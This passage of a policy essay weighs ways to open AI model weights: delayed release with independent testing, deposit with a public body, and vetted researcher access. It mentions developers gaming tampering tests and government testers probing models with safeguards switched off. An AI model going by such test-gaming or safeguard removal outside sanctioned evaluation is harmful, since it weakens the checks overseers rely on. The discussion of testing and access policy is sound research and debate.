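Developers usually want their models to look safe, but a mandate would also give those that want to keep their weights secret a reason to make their models look dangerous. Such a developer could skip filtering that might bring a model under the threshold, or try to get the highest possible score on the tests. Independent testers would therefore have to run the tests, which would need to include the kinds of tampering that a published model would face. *Open Technical Problems* lists realistic tampering tests as an unsolved problem.

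Instead of publishing at launch, a developer could deposit its weights, code and data records with a public body, which would release them once the delay ended and the model passed its tests. The files would then survive if the company lost its copies or went bankrupt, and the company couldn't quietly change them before release. Testers would have a fixed copy to examine, and a public data trust could use it as a reference to check which model a company is selling. But one body would hold the most valuable files of every major developer. A thief would get everything at once, and would be the only person outside the companies to have it. The body would need security at least as good as the best company's, which few public agencies could afford today.

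Vetted access avoids publication. Approved researchers could work with a model on the developer's or a public body's computers, without being able to take the weights away. Governments already get similar access. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off. In April 2026, Anthropic took a similar approach for defenders, offering Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

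That head start didn't last long. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Restricting one company's model helps only until another developer catches up, and the advantage ends once an open model does.

In Anthropic's scheme, the company also decided who counted as trusted. A law could give that decision to an independent body and reserve places for small software projects, foreign universities and critics of the company. Even then, the people who wrote the training data couldn't use the model and would benefit only from what the researchers found. Vetted access therefore gives the public much less for its data than release would, and is reasonable mainly for models too dangerous to publish.
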